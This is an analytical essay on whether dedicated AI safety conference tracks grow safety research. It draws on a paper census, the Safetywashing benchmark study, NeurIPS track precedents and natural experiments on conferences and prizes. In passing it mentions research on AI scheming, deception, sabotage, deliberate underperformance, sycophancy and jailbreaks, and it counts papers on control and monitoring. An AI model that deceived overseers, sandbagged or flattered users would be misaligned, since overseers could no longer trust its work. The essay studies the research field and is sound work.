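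Since 2024 the share of conference papers about safety has continued to rise by about two percentage points a year. If the rise came from a one-off rush to relabel existing work, it should have levelled off by now, unless the reward for relabelling kept growing. Continued growth is consistent with researchers gradually learning a new field, but also with the continued spread of language models.

A better test would use AAAI, which the census leaves out. Researchers could classify AAAI's papers since 2019 in the same way and see whether safety's share rose faster there than at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS after the alignment track opened. They would need to include AAAI's main track, because authors may have moved their safety papers from one track to the other. They would also need to check whether the new papers would otherwise have gone to the other three conferences, because the track could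 then appear to have created new research when it had only moved papers.

### Who writes the new papers

The census also searched the full text of the safety papers for a list of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then checked whether each name was an affiliation, an acknowledgement or only a passing mention. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a connection to something on the list. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, or 16%. (The authors couldn't retrieve the text of 45 papers from ICML because their titles had changed.)

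Papers from outside this group therefore went from four to 804, accounting for about 85% of the growth. The 2019 percentage means little on its own, since one paper would change it by 11 points, but the absolute numbers clearly show that the tracked organisations publish far more than they used to and that everyone else's output has grown much faster.

The authors estimate that the search missed about 10% of affiliations. Correcting for this would raise the 150 to about 167, still less than a fifth of the total. The list itself is a bigger limitation, because a professor who has worked on alignment for years at an unlisted university counts as an outsider, as do her students. The outsiders are therefore better described as "untracked" than as "new to safety".

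Google DeepMind had an author on 107 of the safety papers since 2019 but led 42 of them, because its researchers often work on projects that other institutions lead. MATS, a fellowship programme that trains people to do safety research, led the most, with 48. Such fellowships could bring newcomers into the field without any help from a conference.

Direct philanthropic funding seems to explain only a small part of the growth. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, about 5% of the total, and no other philanthropic funder appears in more than ten. These figures are minimums, because the search covered only part of each paper's acknowledgements and a grant can also influence people who never receive one.

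The optimistic reading is that safety has become an ordinary subject, which hundreds of researchers have taken up without employment or funding from a safety organisation. Some of the new topics support this reading because they can't be old projects relabelled as safety. For example, no language model could recognise a test in 2019, so there were no older projects on that ability to relabel.

ETO's citation figures give another reason to think that people might have moved to safety research by choice. The average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. A researcher who expected a safety paper to be cited more would have a career reason to write one, whether or not a safety track existed. But a few famous papers can raise an average a lot, and ETO counts some work as safety that the census would classify differently.

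A sceptic could argue that much of the growth is ordinary language-model research that authors now describe as safety. The largest topics make this plausible. Someone who trained models to follow instructions could call that work "alignment" in 2024 without changing the experiments, and the census can't be used to separate such relabelling from real growth.

Many authors probably fall between these two descriptions. For example, a researcher who attacked image classifiers in 2019 and attacks chatbots in 2026 is studying a different system with mostly the same methods. The new work may be much more useful for the safety of advanced AI, but it is weak evidence that a safety venue attracted anyone, because much of the field also moved to language models.

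The census data are public, so someone could estimate how common each case is by drawing 200 of the 804 untracked papers at random and comparing each with what its senior author published before 2023. Senior authors are the better choice because many first authors are students with no earlier papers. The comparison would separate new questions from new descriptions, but it wouldn't show whether a venue caused the change.

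### Safety benchmarks that track capability

The best-known study of relabelling looks at benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether models score higher on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable. If so, a company can train a larger model and present its higher score as progress on safety.

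Ren and colleagues combined results from 12 capability benchmarks, which test things like mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense, into one capability score. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test results that best captures how models differ. For 26 chat models, this score accounted for 71% of the variation in the benchmark results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the order is identical, and −100% means it is reversed.

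| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts correctly | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| TAP | Resists automatically generated jailbreaks | −42.8% |
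| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By that standard, the first four safety benchmarks in the table are hard to distinguish from tests of capability. Ren and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about roughly half of the benchmarks they examined. More capable models did worse on the benchmarks with negative correlations, so training a more capable model would not by itself improve those scores.

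The choice of metric can matter as much as the subject. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another, the root-mean-square calibration error, had a 20.1% correlation. The Brier score combines calibration error with a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate, so a more accurate model can get a better score without being better calibrated.

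Ren and colleagues suggest three reasons why capabilities research gets labeled as safety research, though they don't measure how common each one is. People may assume that work from a safety team or a famous safety researcher is about safety, companies may want to appear responsible, and researchers may present their work as safety research to appeal to funders. A safety track could add a fourth reason, since authors would also want to appeal to its reviewers.

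The results are hard to apply to the census because they describe benchmarks, not papers. Ren and colleagues didn't test interpretability, the largest topic, because it had no well-established benchmarks. They found high correlations for popular benchmarks in alignment and scalable oversight, two topics that make up 27% of the safety papers, but low or negative correlations for jailbreaks, a common subject in red-teaming. The results therefore don't show that half of all safety papers are capabilities research.

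A paper can also legitimately use a benchmark that correlates with capabilities. Suppose a researcher changes how one model is trained and shows that it repeats fewer misconceptions on TruthfulQA. The correlation across 26 different models is little evidence of whether her method works, because she compared a model with itself. Ren and colleagues accept that holding the model constant can help, but argue that researchers tend to abandon such norms once a benchmark becomes popular.

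Correlation doesn't establish that capability caused the better scores either. Developers who can afford to train the most capable models may also spend more on making them truthful or polite. The correlations with computing power were about as high and have the same weakness.

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a companion post by adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), argues that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that larger models won't solve. They acknowledge that the correlations can change. TruthfulQA seemed less closely tied to scale in weaker models, and they thought sycophancy might follow the same path. A reader, nostalgebraist, objected to the study's use of both correlation and slope (how much a safety score rises with capability), arguing that if every model scores between 70 and 71, a company has little to advertise even if the correlation is perfect. The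 commenter suggested reporting how much scores vary between models, or relying on the slope alone.

Later studies support the general worry but show that individual correlations are fragile. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models on four benchmarks for AI agents. In one of these, R-Judge, models judge whether records of agents' actions are unsafe. Models' headline scores on R-Judge had a correlation of 0.76 with their scores on a test of general knowledge, but the rate at which they correctly recognised harmless records had a correlation of only 0.16. The second correlation was 0.85 when the researchers had tested only nine models. The headline score was also easy to game, because a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results.

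Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison, of 53 models on 56 benchmarks, in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Benchmarks for ethics and bias, among others, agreed more closely with capability benchmarks than with each other. Accuracy on the BBQ question set, a popular measure of bias, behaved more like a reasoning test. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, and of whether they refuse harmless ones, did measure something distinct, and models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. How researchers scored the answers often mattered more than the concept they wanted to test.

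Showing that a benchmark is unrelated to capability doesn't establish what it measures. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reuses the data from *Safetywashing* to compare nine benchmarks that had passed that paper's test. Apart from three on jailbreaks, many correlated very little with one another. Desai and colleagues caution that such disagreement needn't mean the tests are bad, because safety may consist of many separate properties. If so, a paper that reports progress on "safety" from one benchmark has shown progress on only one of those properties.

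This makes relabelling easier, because reviewers can't rely on a benchmark's name to judge whether a paper is about safety. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and also found serious shortcomings. *Safetywashing* recommends reporting how strongly each new safety test correlates with capability. A safety track could help by following this recommendation, but AAAI's published criteria for its alignment track don't include it.

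### What is missing from the proceedings

Some subjects that safety researchers often discuss barely appear in the census. Over the eight years it covers, it found nine papers on control, which means preventing harm from an AI system even if it is misaligned. It found five on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a dangerous trait so that they can study it, and two on the welfare of AI systems.

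These numbers partly reflect the method, which assigns each safety paper only one topic. A paper that trains a deceptive model and then tests a way to catch it could count as scheming, monitoring, control or model organisms. Some of the 34 papers on scheming and deception and the 53 on monitoring may well use model organisms. It is harder to explain this way why so few papers are about AI welfare, since that topic overlaps with few others.

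Authors may also prefer to publish elsewhere. Someone at a company or nonprofit who wants colleagues to use a result next month has little reason to wait for a conference, particularly if her employer doesn't reward conference papers. The census leaves out preprints, company reports, blog posts and workshop papers, where much safety research appears. *I Had Claude Read Every AI Safety Paper Since 2020* describes another database built with a language model's help, and its creator has been working on adding posts from safety researchers' forums.

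The conferences' workshops do attract this kind of work, including the papers on sabotage and deliberate underperformance at ICLR's Trustworthy AI Workshop. The researchers chose to bring these papers to a conference, so they want readers outside the forums too. Some of the papers may later reach a main track, and others may be too small or preliminary for one.

Main-track reviewers may also reject such papers more often. A reviewer could object that a model trained to misbehave reveals little about models in ordinary use, or that the welfare of AI systems isn't a machine-learning question. ICLR keeps rejected submissions online, so researchers could test this by classifying all submissions and comparing acceptance rates by topic. If ICLR received only a handful of submissions on model organisms, researchers are sending that work elsewhere. But if it received a hundred and accepted three,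 a track with more sympathetic reviewers could make a real difference.

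## What other new tracks and rules did at the same conferences

In 2021 NeurIPS opened a track for work on datasets and benchmarks, which the track's founders thought the main track undervalued. Their argument was much the same as the argument for a safety track, and the track has run long enough to have a record. Two other changes are also useful comparisons. In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring authors to write about the social consequences of their research. In 2024 ICML began accepting *position papers*, which argue for a view about what the field should do, and NeurIPS followed a year later.

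### A track for datasets and benchmarks

Before NeurIPS created its Datasets and Benchmarks track in 2021, it accepted fewer than five papers a year that focused on a new dataset, and about ten that systematically compared algorithms across many datasets. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track* (Vanschoren and Yeung, 2021) attributed this to incentives, because a record score on a famous benchmark helped get a paper accepted, while papers that tested methods on less familiar, more realistic data were harder to publish.

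The main track's reviewing rules also didn't suit datasets. They require anonymous papers, but authors often can't hide who is hosting a dataset. Reviewers also need to check things that don't apply to a paper about an algorithm, such as how the authors collected the data and whether other people will still be able to download it in a few years. The new track therefore let reviewers see authors' names and had its own criteria for documentation, ethics and access.

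Vanschoren and Yeung, in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers*, report 484 submissions in the first year. The track has grown a lot since then:

| Year | Submitted | Accepted | Track's acceptance rate | Main track's acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 484 | 174 | 36.0% | About 26% |
| 2022 | 447 | 163 | 36.5% | – |
| 2023 | 987 | 322 | 32.6% | 26.1% |
| 2024 | 1,820 | 460 | 25.3% | 25.8% |
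| 2025 | 1,995 | – | – | 24.5% |

The 2022 submission count is slightly uncertain. NeurIPS reported it as 447 in that year's fact sheet and as 487 a year later. Only 447 matches the published acceptance rate.

### New datasets or old ones in a new place?

Almost all of the 174 papers accepted in 2021 were additional for NeurIPS, because the main track had accepted only about 15 such papers a year. They may not have been additional for the field as a whole. The main track could have rejected some of these datasets in earlier years, and others would have gone to a conference on computer vision or language, or to a data journal. About a fifth of the accepted papers were related to computer vision.

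The timetable also suggests that most of the first year's papers came from work already under way. Vanschoren and Yeung announced the track on 7 April 2021, with deadlines on 4 June and 23 August. Authors had eight weeks before the first deadline and just under 20 before the second, which is not long to plan, collect and document a large dataset.

A backlog of unpublished datasets is a less convincing explanation for the later years, because it should have run down by 2025, when submissions were more than four times those in 2021. According to NeurIPS, 84% of accepted papers introduced a new dataset in 2025, compared with about 80% in 2021, so the track hasn't grown by moving away from its original subject. People were evidently producing many more datasets, but language models had also created a huge demand for new tests, and the organisers noticed the same turn towards language models in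 the main track. Some of the growth would have happened without the special track, perhaps at other conferences.

The yearly figures are mixed evidence that authors respond to their chance of acceptance. Submissions fell by 8% in 2022, even though the track had accepted 36% of them the year before, ten percentage points more than the main track. Submissions more than doubled in 2023. By then NeurIPS had moved the track's papers from separate proceedings into the main ones, as NeurIPS's *Datasets and Benchmarks* explains, which may have made the papers worth more to their authors. The release of ChatGPT six months before the usual early-summer deadline may also have contributed to the increase.

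The track's advantage in acceptance rates disappeared in 2024. The next year, its submissions grew by only 10%, while main-track submissions grew by 38%. This fits the incentive model, but NeurIPS had also introduced stricter rules on hosting and documenting datasets, which made submitting more work. The track may also have already reached most of the people who make datasets.

Nobody seems to have checked how many of the 174 papers from 2021 were online before the track was announced, or how many of their authors had never made a dataset before.

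### What it took to gain equal standing

The organisers of NeurIPS's Datasets and Benchmarks track worked to bring it closer to the main track. *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025) describes shared recruitment of reviewers and a joint policy on late or careless reviews. The chairs also adopted most of the main track's procedures, after years in which their track had largely set its own standards. According to NeurIPS, one of the conference's four best papers in 2025 came from the Datasets and Benchmarks track. The move from separate proceedings to this point took about four years, so AAAI's alignment track, with two published volumes, is still young by comparison.

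The main track's scoring system caused a problem because a dataset is less often technically wrong than an algorithm, so reviewers' scores tended to be high and close together. A dataset's value also depends partly on taste, since one that fills a gap in a small field may be worth as much as one on a popular problem. The chairs therefore asked senior area chairs to rank the papers they were responsible for and to explain the merits of any that scored below the track's average of 4.25. A safety track would probably need something similar, because a safety paper's importance is also partly a matter of taste.

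Equal standing may also bring back the preferences the track was meant to escape. In a survey of 851 authors, 58% agreed the new requirements for datasets had made reviews fairer or more thorough, but 25% thought review quality needed to improve. Some of this second group complained that reviewers cared more about new methods than about real-world impact. Vanschoren and Yeung had made a similar complaint about the main track in 2021. If a safety track gained prestige by copying the main track's standards, careful work with no new method could suffer in the same way.

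The boundary between NeurIPS's main track and its Datasets and Benchmarks track has never been strict. In 2021 NeurIPS left the final choice to authors, and in 2024 it still allowed them to submit datasets to the main track. In 2026 the organisers renamed the Datasets and Benchmarks track Evaluations and Datasets and widened its scope to include studies of how researchers test AI systems. NeurIPS says authors previously sent some of this work to the main track, so if the renamed track grows in 2026, part of the increase will be work that has moved from there.

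The wider scope helps safety researchers because it covers red-teaming, audits, negative results and papers that don't beat an earlier method. The doctoral student with a test set of false answers could submit it there, even though NeurIPS has no subject area for safety. The track's best paper in 2024, "The PRISM Alignment Dataset", was already close to the subject. It reports feedback on language models from people in 75 countries, collected to study whose preferences the models should follow. A track can apparently attract safety research without having safety in its name, if it rewards a kind of work that safety researchers do.

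### The duty to write about consequences

For the 2020 conference, NeurIPS required authors to add a statement on the broader impact of their work, including its ethical aspects and its good and bad consequences for society. If they could foresee none, as with some theoretical work, they could say so. Reviewers checked whether the statement was adequate, but the conference didn't reject papers on that basis alone, so authors had little incentive to write a thoughtful statement rather than a vague one.

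For *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read a sample of 300 of these statements and grouped their contents into themes by hand. The statements covered bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, among other topics, and varied in how specific and how certain they were. Some recommended ways to reduce the harms they described. The requirement got researchers to write about such concerns in papers where many would otherwise have left them out.

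In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2022) collected the statements from all of that year's accepted papers. They compared subjects, regions and types of employer by how far authors engaged with the task and whether they discussed harms as well as benefits. One of their main lessons was that organisers need to create the right incentives. They also called for clearer guidance and more openness and discussion.

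Both studies examined finished text, so neither could show that the requirement had led an author to drop a project or change an experiment. Showing that would require knowing what the author had planned. Such changes were unlikely in 2020 anyway, because NeurIPS introduced the rule only months before the deadline. The effect might have come later, if researchers who expected to write a statement began to think about harms when they chose a project. But NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist in 2021, so nobody can observe what several years of the original rule would have done.

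Authors use the checklist to report whether they followed several good practices, including discussing possible negative effects on society. They can answer no and explain why. A checklist is easier to complete and review than an essay, but it requires less thought. In 2026 NeurIPS doesn't require a checklist for position papers, although many of them are about AI's effects on society.

The share of papers flagged for ethics review probably depends more on what reviewers notice and how the organisers instruct them than on changes in the research itself. At NeurIPS, reviewers can flag a paper, which then goes to ethics specialists. They flagged 474 papers in 2022 and 502 in 2023, but submissions grew faster, so the share fell from 4.37% to 3.77%. NeurIPS took this and a fall in flagged dataset papers as signs that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. In 2024 reviewers flagged 958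 papers, or 5.48% of submissions, which by the same reasoning would mean that researchers were taking ethics less seriously than in 2022. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers in 2021, they seldom flagged the same ones, so small changes in the rate mean little.

The datasets track shows the effect of a requirement more clearly. In 2025 NeurIPS required authors to describe their datasets in Croissant, a format that software can read, and most accepted papers complied. Some initial submissions had gaps, and 11.9% lacked licence information. Very few authors used an optional extension that covers how they collected the data, its biases and any sensitive content. The organisers suggested that authors needed clearer instructions and better software, but the most obvious difference is that only the basic description was compulsory.

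NeurIPS then made the extension compulsory for 2026, according to its May newsletter (NeurIPS, 2026). This should greatly increase the number of datasets with information about bias. Someone would have to examine the data to find out whether the datasets also become less biased.

### Position papers and the price of text

ICML said it opened its position paper track in 2024 because many important contributions didn't fit the mould of a traditional research paper. Unlike the main track, it asks reviewers to judge whether a position is compelling and deserves more attention, regardless of whether they agree with it. This matters for safety because a reviewer who thinks worries about advanced AI are speculative should still be able to recommend a good paper about them.

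NeurIPS followed in 2025 with similar criteria. For 2026, it put more weight on rigour and warned authors that an urgent or important position doesn't excuse a weak argument. Authors must also explain in up to 250 words why their paper belongs in this track and not another.

The first NeurIPS position paper track was much more selective than the main track. Engelhardt and Gorman, in *Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track*, report that they rejected 140 of 657 submissions without review. After withdrawals, 496 papers remained, and the conference accepted 40 of them, or about 8% (NeurIPS (2025)). The main track accepted 24.5% that year. The chairs wanted to give each paper more attention, but authors complained that accepting so few limited the range of views.

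Engelhardt and Gorman also noticed many "semi-technical" submissions, which presented their authors' own technical method with benchmark results and argued that the community should adopt it. The chairs rejected them without review because they belonged in the main track. This looks very much like relabelling. Engelhardt and Gorman don't say how many of the 140 rejected papers were semi-technical, and others were rejected for their formatting or an unclear argument. Still, this is more direct evidence of relabelling than any available for safety tracks, and it appeared in the first year.

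According to NeurIPS, many people thought the 2025 track was biased against technical topics. The organisers attributed this partly to the papers they had screened out, but accepted that their reviewers may have been too similar in expertise. About 35% of the reviewers were unresponsive, and the resulting delay caused some authors to miss other conferences' deadlines. For 2026, the organisers planned to recruit reviewers from a pool shared with the other tracks. A safety track that relied on a small group of reviewers could have the same problems.

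In 2026 submissions rose by 47%, to 969, despite the previous year's 8% acceptance rate. The organisers had promised rates closer to those of other tracks, which may have encouraged people. Another possible reason is that AI had made such papers much cheaper to write. The track requires people to write the final text themselves, apart from copy-editing and similar small changes. NeurIPS (2026) checked this with Pangram, a program that splits a paper into passages and estimates whether each contains AI-generated text. These are the shares of papers in which the program flagged at least 90% of the passages:

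| Track | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Position papers | 11.9% | 42.7% |
| Datasets and evaluations (a sample) | 0.8% | 9.3% |

If the 536 position papers that the organisers tested from 2025 were typical, about 579 submissions fell below the 90% mark that year and about 555 did in 2026. By this measure, papers with heavy AI use account for all of the growth, so the rise in submissions is weak evidence of more interest in the format. This doesn't prove that AI caused the growth. With a stricter mark of 100%, the number of papers below the mark rose by about 15%. The program also flags fewer papers when it looks at shorter passages, and some authors may have used AI to write papers that they would otherwise have written by hand.

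The organisers rejected 178 of the 969 papers and asked for evidence that another 123 had followed the rule. In 22 of the rejected papers, the program flagged at least half of the text, though the authors had declared that they used no AI or had made no declaration. Authors had to make these declarations when they submitted, and the organisers concluded that the declarations were unreliable. A statement about a paper's relevance to safety would be even harder to verify, because no program can detect whether the author means it.

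It is unclear how much of this work concerns safety or governance, since neither conference seems to publish a breakdown by topic. The organisers did invite papers on these subjects. Wagstaff (2023), in *ICML 2024 Call for Position Papers*, mentions the AI safety community among the example topics, and Engelhardt and Rudin, in *NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track*, ask how machine learning could serve good or destructive ends in government, the military and public policy. Even if all 40 position papers at NeurIPS in 2025 had been about safety, they would have been few compared with the 744 safety papers that the census found in the main programmes of three conferences that year. Position papers could still matter by persuading other people to study a problem, which a count of papers would not measure.

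### How far the comparisons apply to safety

The three changes gave authors different reasons to respond, and a safety track has something in common with each:

| Change | What authors got | What a safety track shares | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets and benchmarks | Credit for work that was hard to publish | Its own chairs and criteria, and papers in the proceedings | A dataset is easy to recognise, and safety research isn't |
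| Impact statements | An obligation, with almost no reward | Authors have to write about how their work relates to wider concerns | Authors choose whether to enter a safety track |
| Position papers | A new format that needs no experiments | Reviewers have to judge importance and fit | Most safety papers still need experiments |

The datasets track is the most encouraging precedent, but it started from a much lower base than a safety track would. NeurIPS had been accepting about 15 papers a year on datasets, so there was good reason to think that the main track was keeping such work out. Safety papers already made up about 6% of those in the census in 2025, so a safety track is less likely to produce a twelvefold increase, except perhaps in subjects still rare in the proceedings, such as control and model organisms.

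Datasets are also useful to almost everyone in machine learning, so a researcher who publishes a good one can expect capabilities researchers to use and cite it, whatever the track's reputation. A paper on supervising systems more capable than people has a smaller audience for now, so its author depends more on the conference for recognition.

How easily reviewers can tell whether a paper belongs in a track also affects relabelling. It is harder to check whether a paper on image generation is about alignment than whether a paper contains a dataset, which reviewers can try to download. In this respect a safety track is closer to the position paper tracks, where chairs had to decide which papers belonged and authors objected to the results. AI has also made it very easy to write the new introduction that relabelling requires.

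The impact statements are the most discouraging precedent, but they applied to everyone, including people with no interest in the subject and no reward for taking it seriously. A track can make its rules a condition of something authors want. Researchers who wanted a dataset paper at NeurIPS accepted rules on hosting and documentation, and 63% of authors in the 2025 survey rated those rules effective in improving standards. An alignment track could likewise enforce what *Safetywashing* recommends for new benchmarks. That would change what authors have to measure as well as what they write, provided reviewers look at the results. In the survey of dataset reviewers, 11% said they had judged the paper without opening the dataset.

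## What natural experiments on conferences, prizes and funding show

The datasets track and the other changes at NeurIPS and ICML are weak evidence about cause and effect, because participants chose to take part and language models were transforming the field at the same time. A natural experiment can avoid these problems. If a chance event such as a storm determines who can attend a conference, the people who miss it should be much like those who attend, and any later difference between the two groups is probably an effect of the conference.

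Nobody seems to have found a natural experiment in safety research. As de Leon and McQuillin point out in *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact* (2020), researchers usually can't tell what would have happened to a conference's papers without the conference, and the ideal test would be to select papers at random. Safety workshops and tracks instead select papers for relevance and quality, from authors who have already decided to submit. The best evidence therefore comes from political science, biomedicine and other parts of computer science. Most of it concerns citations and co-authors, with very little on why researchers choose their topics.

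### A conference that a hurricane stopped

The American Political Science Association cancelled its 2012 annual meeting in New Orleans less than 48 hours before it was due to start on 30 August, because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. The association had expected about 3,000 presenters. The programme was already public, so de Leon and McQuillin could follow what happened to the unpresented papers.

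The researchers compared papers from the cancelled 2012 meeting with papers from the association's three previous meetings. They also looked at the Midwest Political Science Association's meeting, a similar conference that went ahead that April, because 2012 might have been an unusual year for political science in general. In this method, called *difference-in-differences*, the estimated effect of the cancellation is how much further the cancelled meeting's papers fell behind earlier years than the Midwest papers did.

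The dataset covers 29,142 papers, and the citation results use 15,144 of them. Cancelling the conference reduced a paper's chance of receiving at least one citation by about 3 percentage points within two years and about 6 points within four. Of the cancelled meeting's papers, 14.5% received a citation within four years, so holding the conference would have raised their chance of being cited by about two-fifths.

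The size of this effect is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the four-year result runs from almost zero to about 11 points. When de Leon and McQuillin compared papers by the same authors at different meetings, the loss was 9 points. When they used only papers with closely matched characteristics, it was 5 points and no longer statistically significant. Such an effect would be even harder to measure for a safety workshop. By a standard calculation, detecting a 6-point difference takes about 700 papers in each group, but the 2022 NeurIPS workshop had 133 posters.

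The conference seems to have helped new and established authors in different ways. Authors with few or no publications lost citations from political scientists in general, not just from people at the meeting, which suggests that presenting a paper and getting comments had helped them improve or finish their work. More established authors mainly lost citations from people in their own session, which suggests that their talks had advertised their work.

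A student at a safety workshop would probably benefit more from the comments. However, the political science meeting assigns discussants to prepare comments on the papers in a session. Most authors at a workshop such as ICLR's Trustworthy AI Workshop only present a poster. The cancellation also made papers about 6 percentage points less likely to appear on Google Scholar at all within two years. This effect should be smaller in machine learning, where authors often post a paper online before they present it.

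The experiment also doesn't measure the effect that matters most for safety research. All the authors had chosen their topics and prepared their papers before the hurricane, so de Leon and McQuillin could measure the effect of cancelling a meeting, but not the effect of expecting one. If a safety workshop leads people to change what they work on so they can submit to it, they make that change months before the workshop.

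### The co-authors who never met

In *Lost in the Storm*, a companion study of the same cancellation, Campos, Leon and McQuillin looked at whether people on the programme later wrote papers together. They followed 17,467 academics and counted only new papers, leaving out those that co-authors had planned to present.

Across the whole dataset, 15.6% of participants later wrote a paper with someone else from the same conference. The cancellation lowered that share by 2.4 percentage points, or about 16%. A simpler calculation suggests that it prevented 76 pairs of co-authors from forming, a small number for a conference with about 4,200 people on its programme.

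The loss was clearest among people from different institutions, since colleagues in the same department can meet without a conference. It was also concentrated among people whose papers shared a broad theme, for whom the conference roughly doubled the chance of working with another participant. The result for themes is less certain, because the effect was only half as large, and not statistically significant, among the people most likely to have attended (sole authors, chairs and discussants).

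Campos and colleagues found no significant fall in the number of papers published, or in the total number of new co-authors, among researchers who missed one conference. These researchers seem to have written with people they knew from elsewhere instead of people they would have met there.

A change of co-author could matter a lot for safety research. If a doctoral student who works on faster training meets an alignment researcher instead of another training specialist, her next paper may be on a different subject. This is probably the most likely way for a meeting to change someone's topic. But Campos and colleagues didn't study the subjects of the later papers, and their result for themes suggests that conferences mostly connect people who already work on similar things. So a safety workshop may be better at introducing two alignment researchers from different universities than at recruiting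 someone from another field.

The format of the meeting also seems to matter. Campos and colleagues found no sign that the political science conference led people in the same session to collaborate. They contrast this with an experiment at Harvard Medical School, where researchers randomly assigned scientists to small brainstorming sessions at an event about a grant. The scientists were 75% more likely to apply for a grant with someone from their own room than with someone from another. Organizers who want a workshop to start collaborations might therefore do better to cut a few talks and put people in small groups, although the grant gave the Harvard scientists an immediate reason to team up.

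### Whether seeing a talk leads to a citation

The hurricane removed the talks, dinners and job interviews all at once. In *Intentional and serendipitous diffusion of ideas*, Teplitskiy, Park and colleagues (2022) used clashes in people's schedules to isolate the effect of the talks. Their data come from Confer, an app that let people at 25 computer science conferences mark the papers they liked and gave them a personal timetable.

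Teplitskiy and colleagues compared people who liked the same paper but differed in whether they had also liked another paper presented at the same time in a different room. Everyone could read the first paper online, but people with a scheduling conflict had only about half the chance of seeing the talk. The comparison covered 83,726 likes by 2,481 people and adjusted for differences in how often papers are cited and how often people cite.

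Within two years, people cited 2.4% of the papers they had marked as liked if they couldn't see the talk. Being able to see it raised this to 3.9%. The rate for unmarked papers in the same session rose from 0.4% to 0.9%, presumably because people who came for one talk stayed for the next. By a rough calculation, these unmarked papers accounted for 30.5% of the extra citations.

The large percentage increases correspond to small numbers of people. If 100 people wanted to see a talk and all of them could, one or two more of them would cite the paper within two years. The 2019 ICLR safety workshop had about 100 attendees in total.

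People might have arranged their timetables to protect the talks they cared about most, which would bias the result. To check this, Teplitskiy and colleagues left out every case without a clash, and the effect for liked papers rose from 1.5 to 4.3 percentage points. They suggest it rose because younger researchers like more papers, have more clashes and learn more from talks. The check supports the conclusion that talks matter, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the estimate almost tripled when the sample changed.

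The most relevant result for topic switching is how the effect varied with people's own research. Teplitskiy and colleagues used a language model to measure how similar each paper's title and abstract were to the person's earlier papers, and divided the results into quarters:

| Distance from the person's own work | Extra chance of citing a liked paper | Extra chance of citing another paper in the session |
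|---|---|---|
| Nearest quarter | 2.7 points | 1.9 points |
| Second quarter | 1.8 points | 0.5 points |
| Third quarter | 0.4 points | 0.2 points |
| Farthest quarter | 1.0 points | −0.1 points |

In the two farthest quarters, none of the effects is statistically significant at the 5% level, possibly because people skipped talks outside their field even when they had time to go. Teplitskiy and colleagues tried to test this with unmarked papers in sessions that people had similar reasons to attend. People still cited the more distant papers less, though this test had weaker controls than the main analysis. The researchers conclude that events designed to expose researchers to distant ideas may have very limited success.

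This suggests that a talk on scalable oversight is unlikely to interest a specialist in image compression in the subject. A talk on detecting false answers from a model's internal activations has a better chance of attracting newcomers, because many people who study interpretability for other reasons already do similar work. The incentive model also predicted that newcomers would come mostly from neighbouring subjects.

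The unplanned discoveries also support the worry that a separate track isolates safety research. People who came for ordinary interpretability papers would hear an alignment paper by accident if it were in the same session. But this depends on people sitting through the session, and walking past a poster is much easier than leaving during a talk.

Most of the data come from two conferences on how people use computers, not from machine learning. A citation also requires much less commitment than a new project, since someone can mention a safety paper in one sentence of an article on faster training and never return to the subject.

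### What happens to a topic after a prize

In *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021) studied 405 prizes, including the Wolf Prize and the Turing Award, that were awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. They linked each prize to the topics on which the winner had published at least ten papers, for a total of 11,539 topics in 19 disciplines.

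They matched each topic with five others from the same discipline that had grown in the same way for the ten years before the prize. The matching covered papers, citations, new and continuing researchers, and the presence of leading scientists. Ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics were ahead of their matches on every measure:

| Measure | Lead over matched topics |
|---|---|
| Papers | 40% |
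| Citations | 33% |
| Researchers new to the topic | 37% |
| Researchers who stayed with the topic | 55% |
| Highly cited scientists from across the discipline | 47% |

The increase in new researchers is the closest these studies come to measuring topic switching. Almost half of the new researchers (46%) were at the start of their careers, which fits the idea that students can take up a topic more easily than professors can. But the share may be similar in the matched topics, since every subject depends on students.

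Jin and colleagues call the relationship non-causal. The prizewinning topics and their matches had grown at similar rates for ten years, so the result can't be explained by committees rewarding topics that were already growing unusually fast. But experts on a committee may be able to tell that a topic is about to grow quickly before the publication figures show it. The link between prizes and topics is also loose, because a winner may have published ten papers on a subject unrelated to the prize. The extra growth is an average, and only 60% of prizewinning topics outgrew their own matches.

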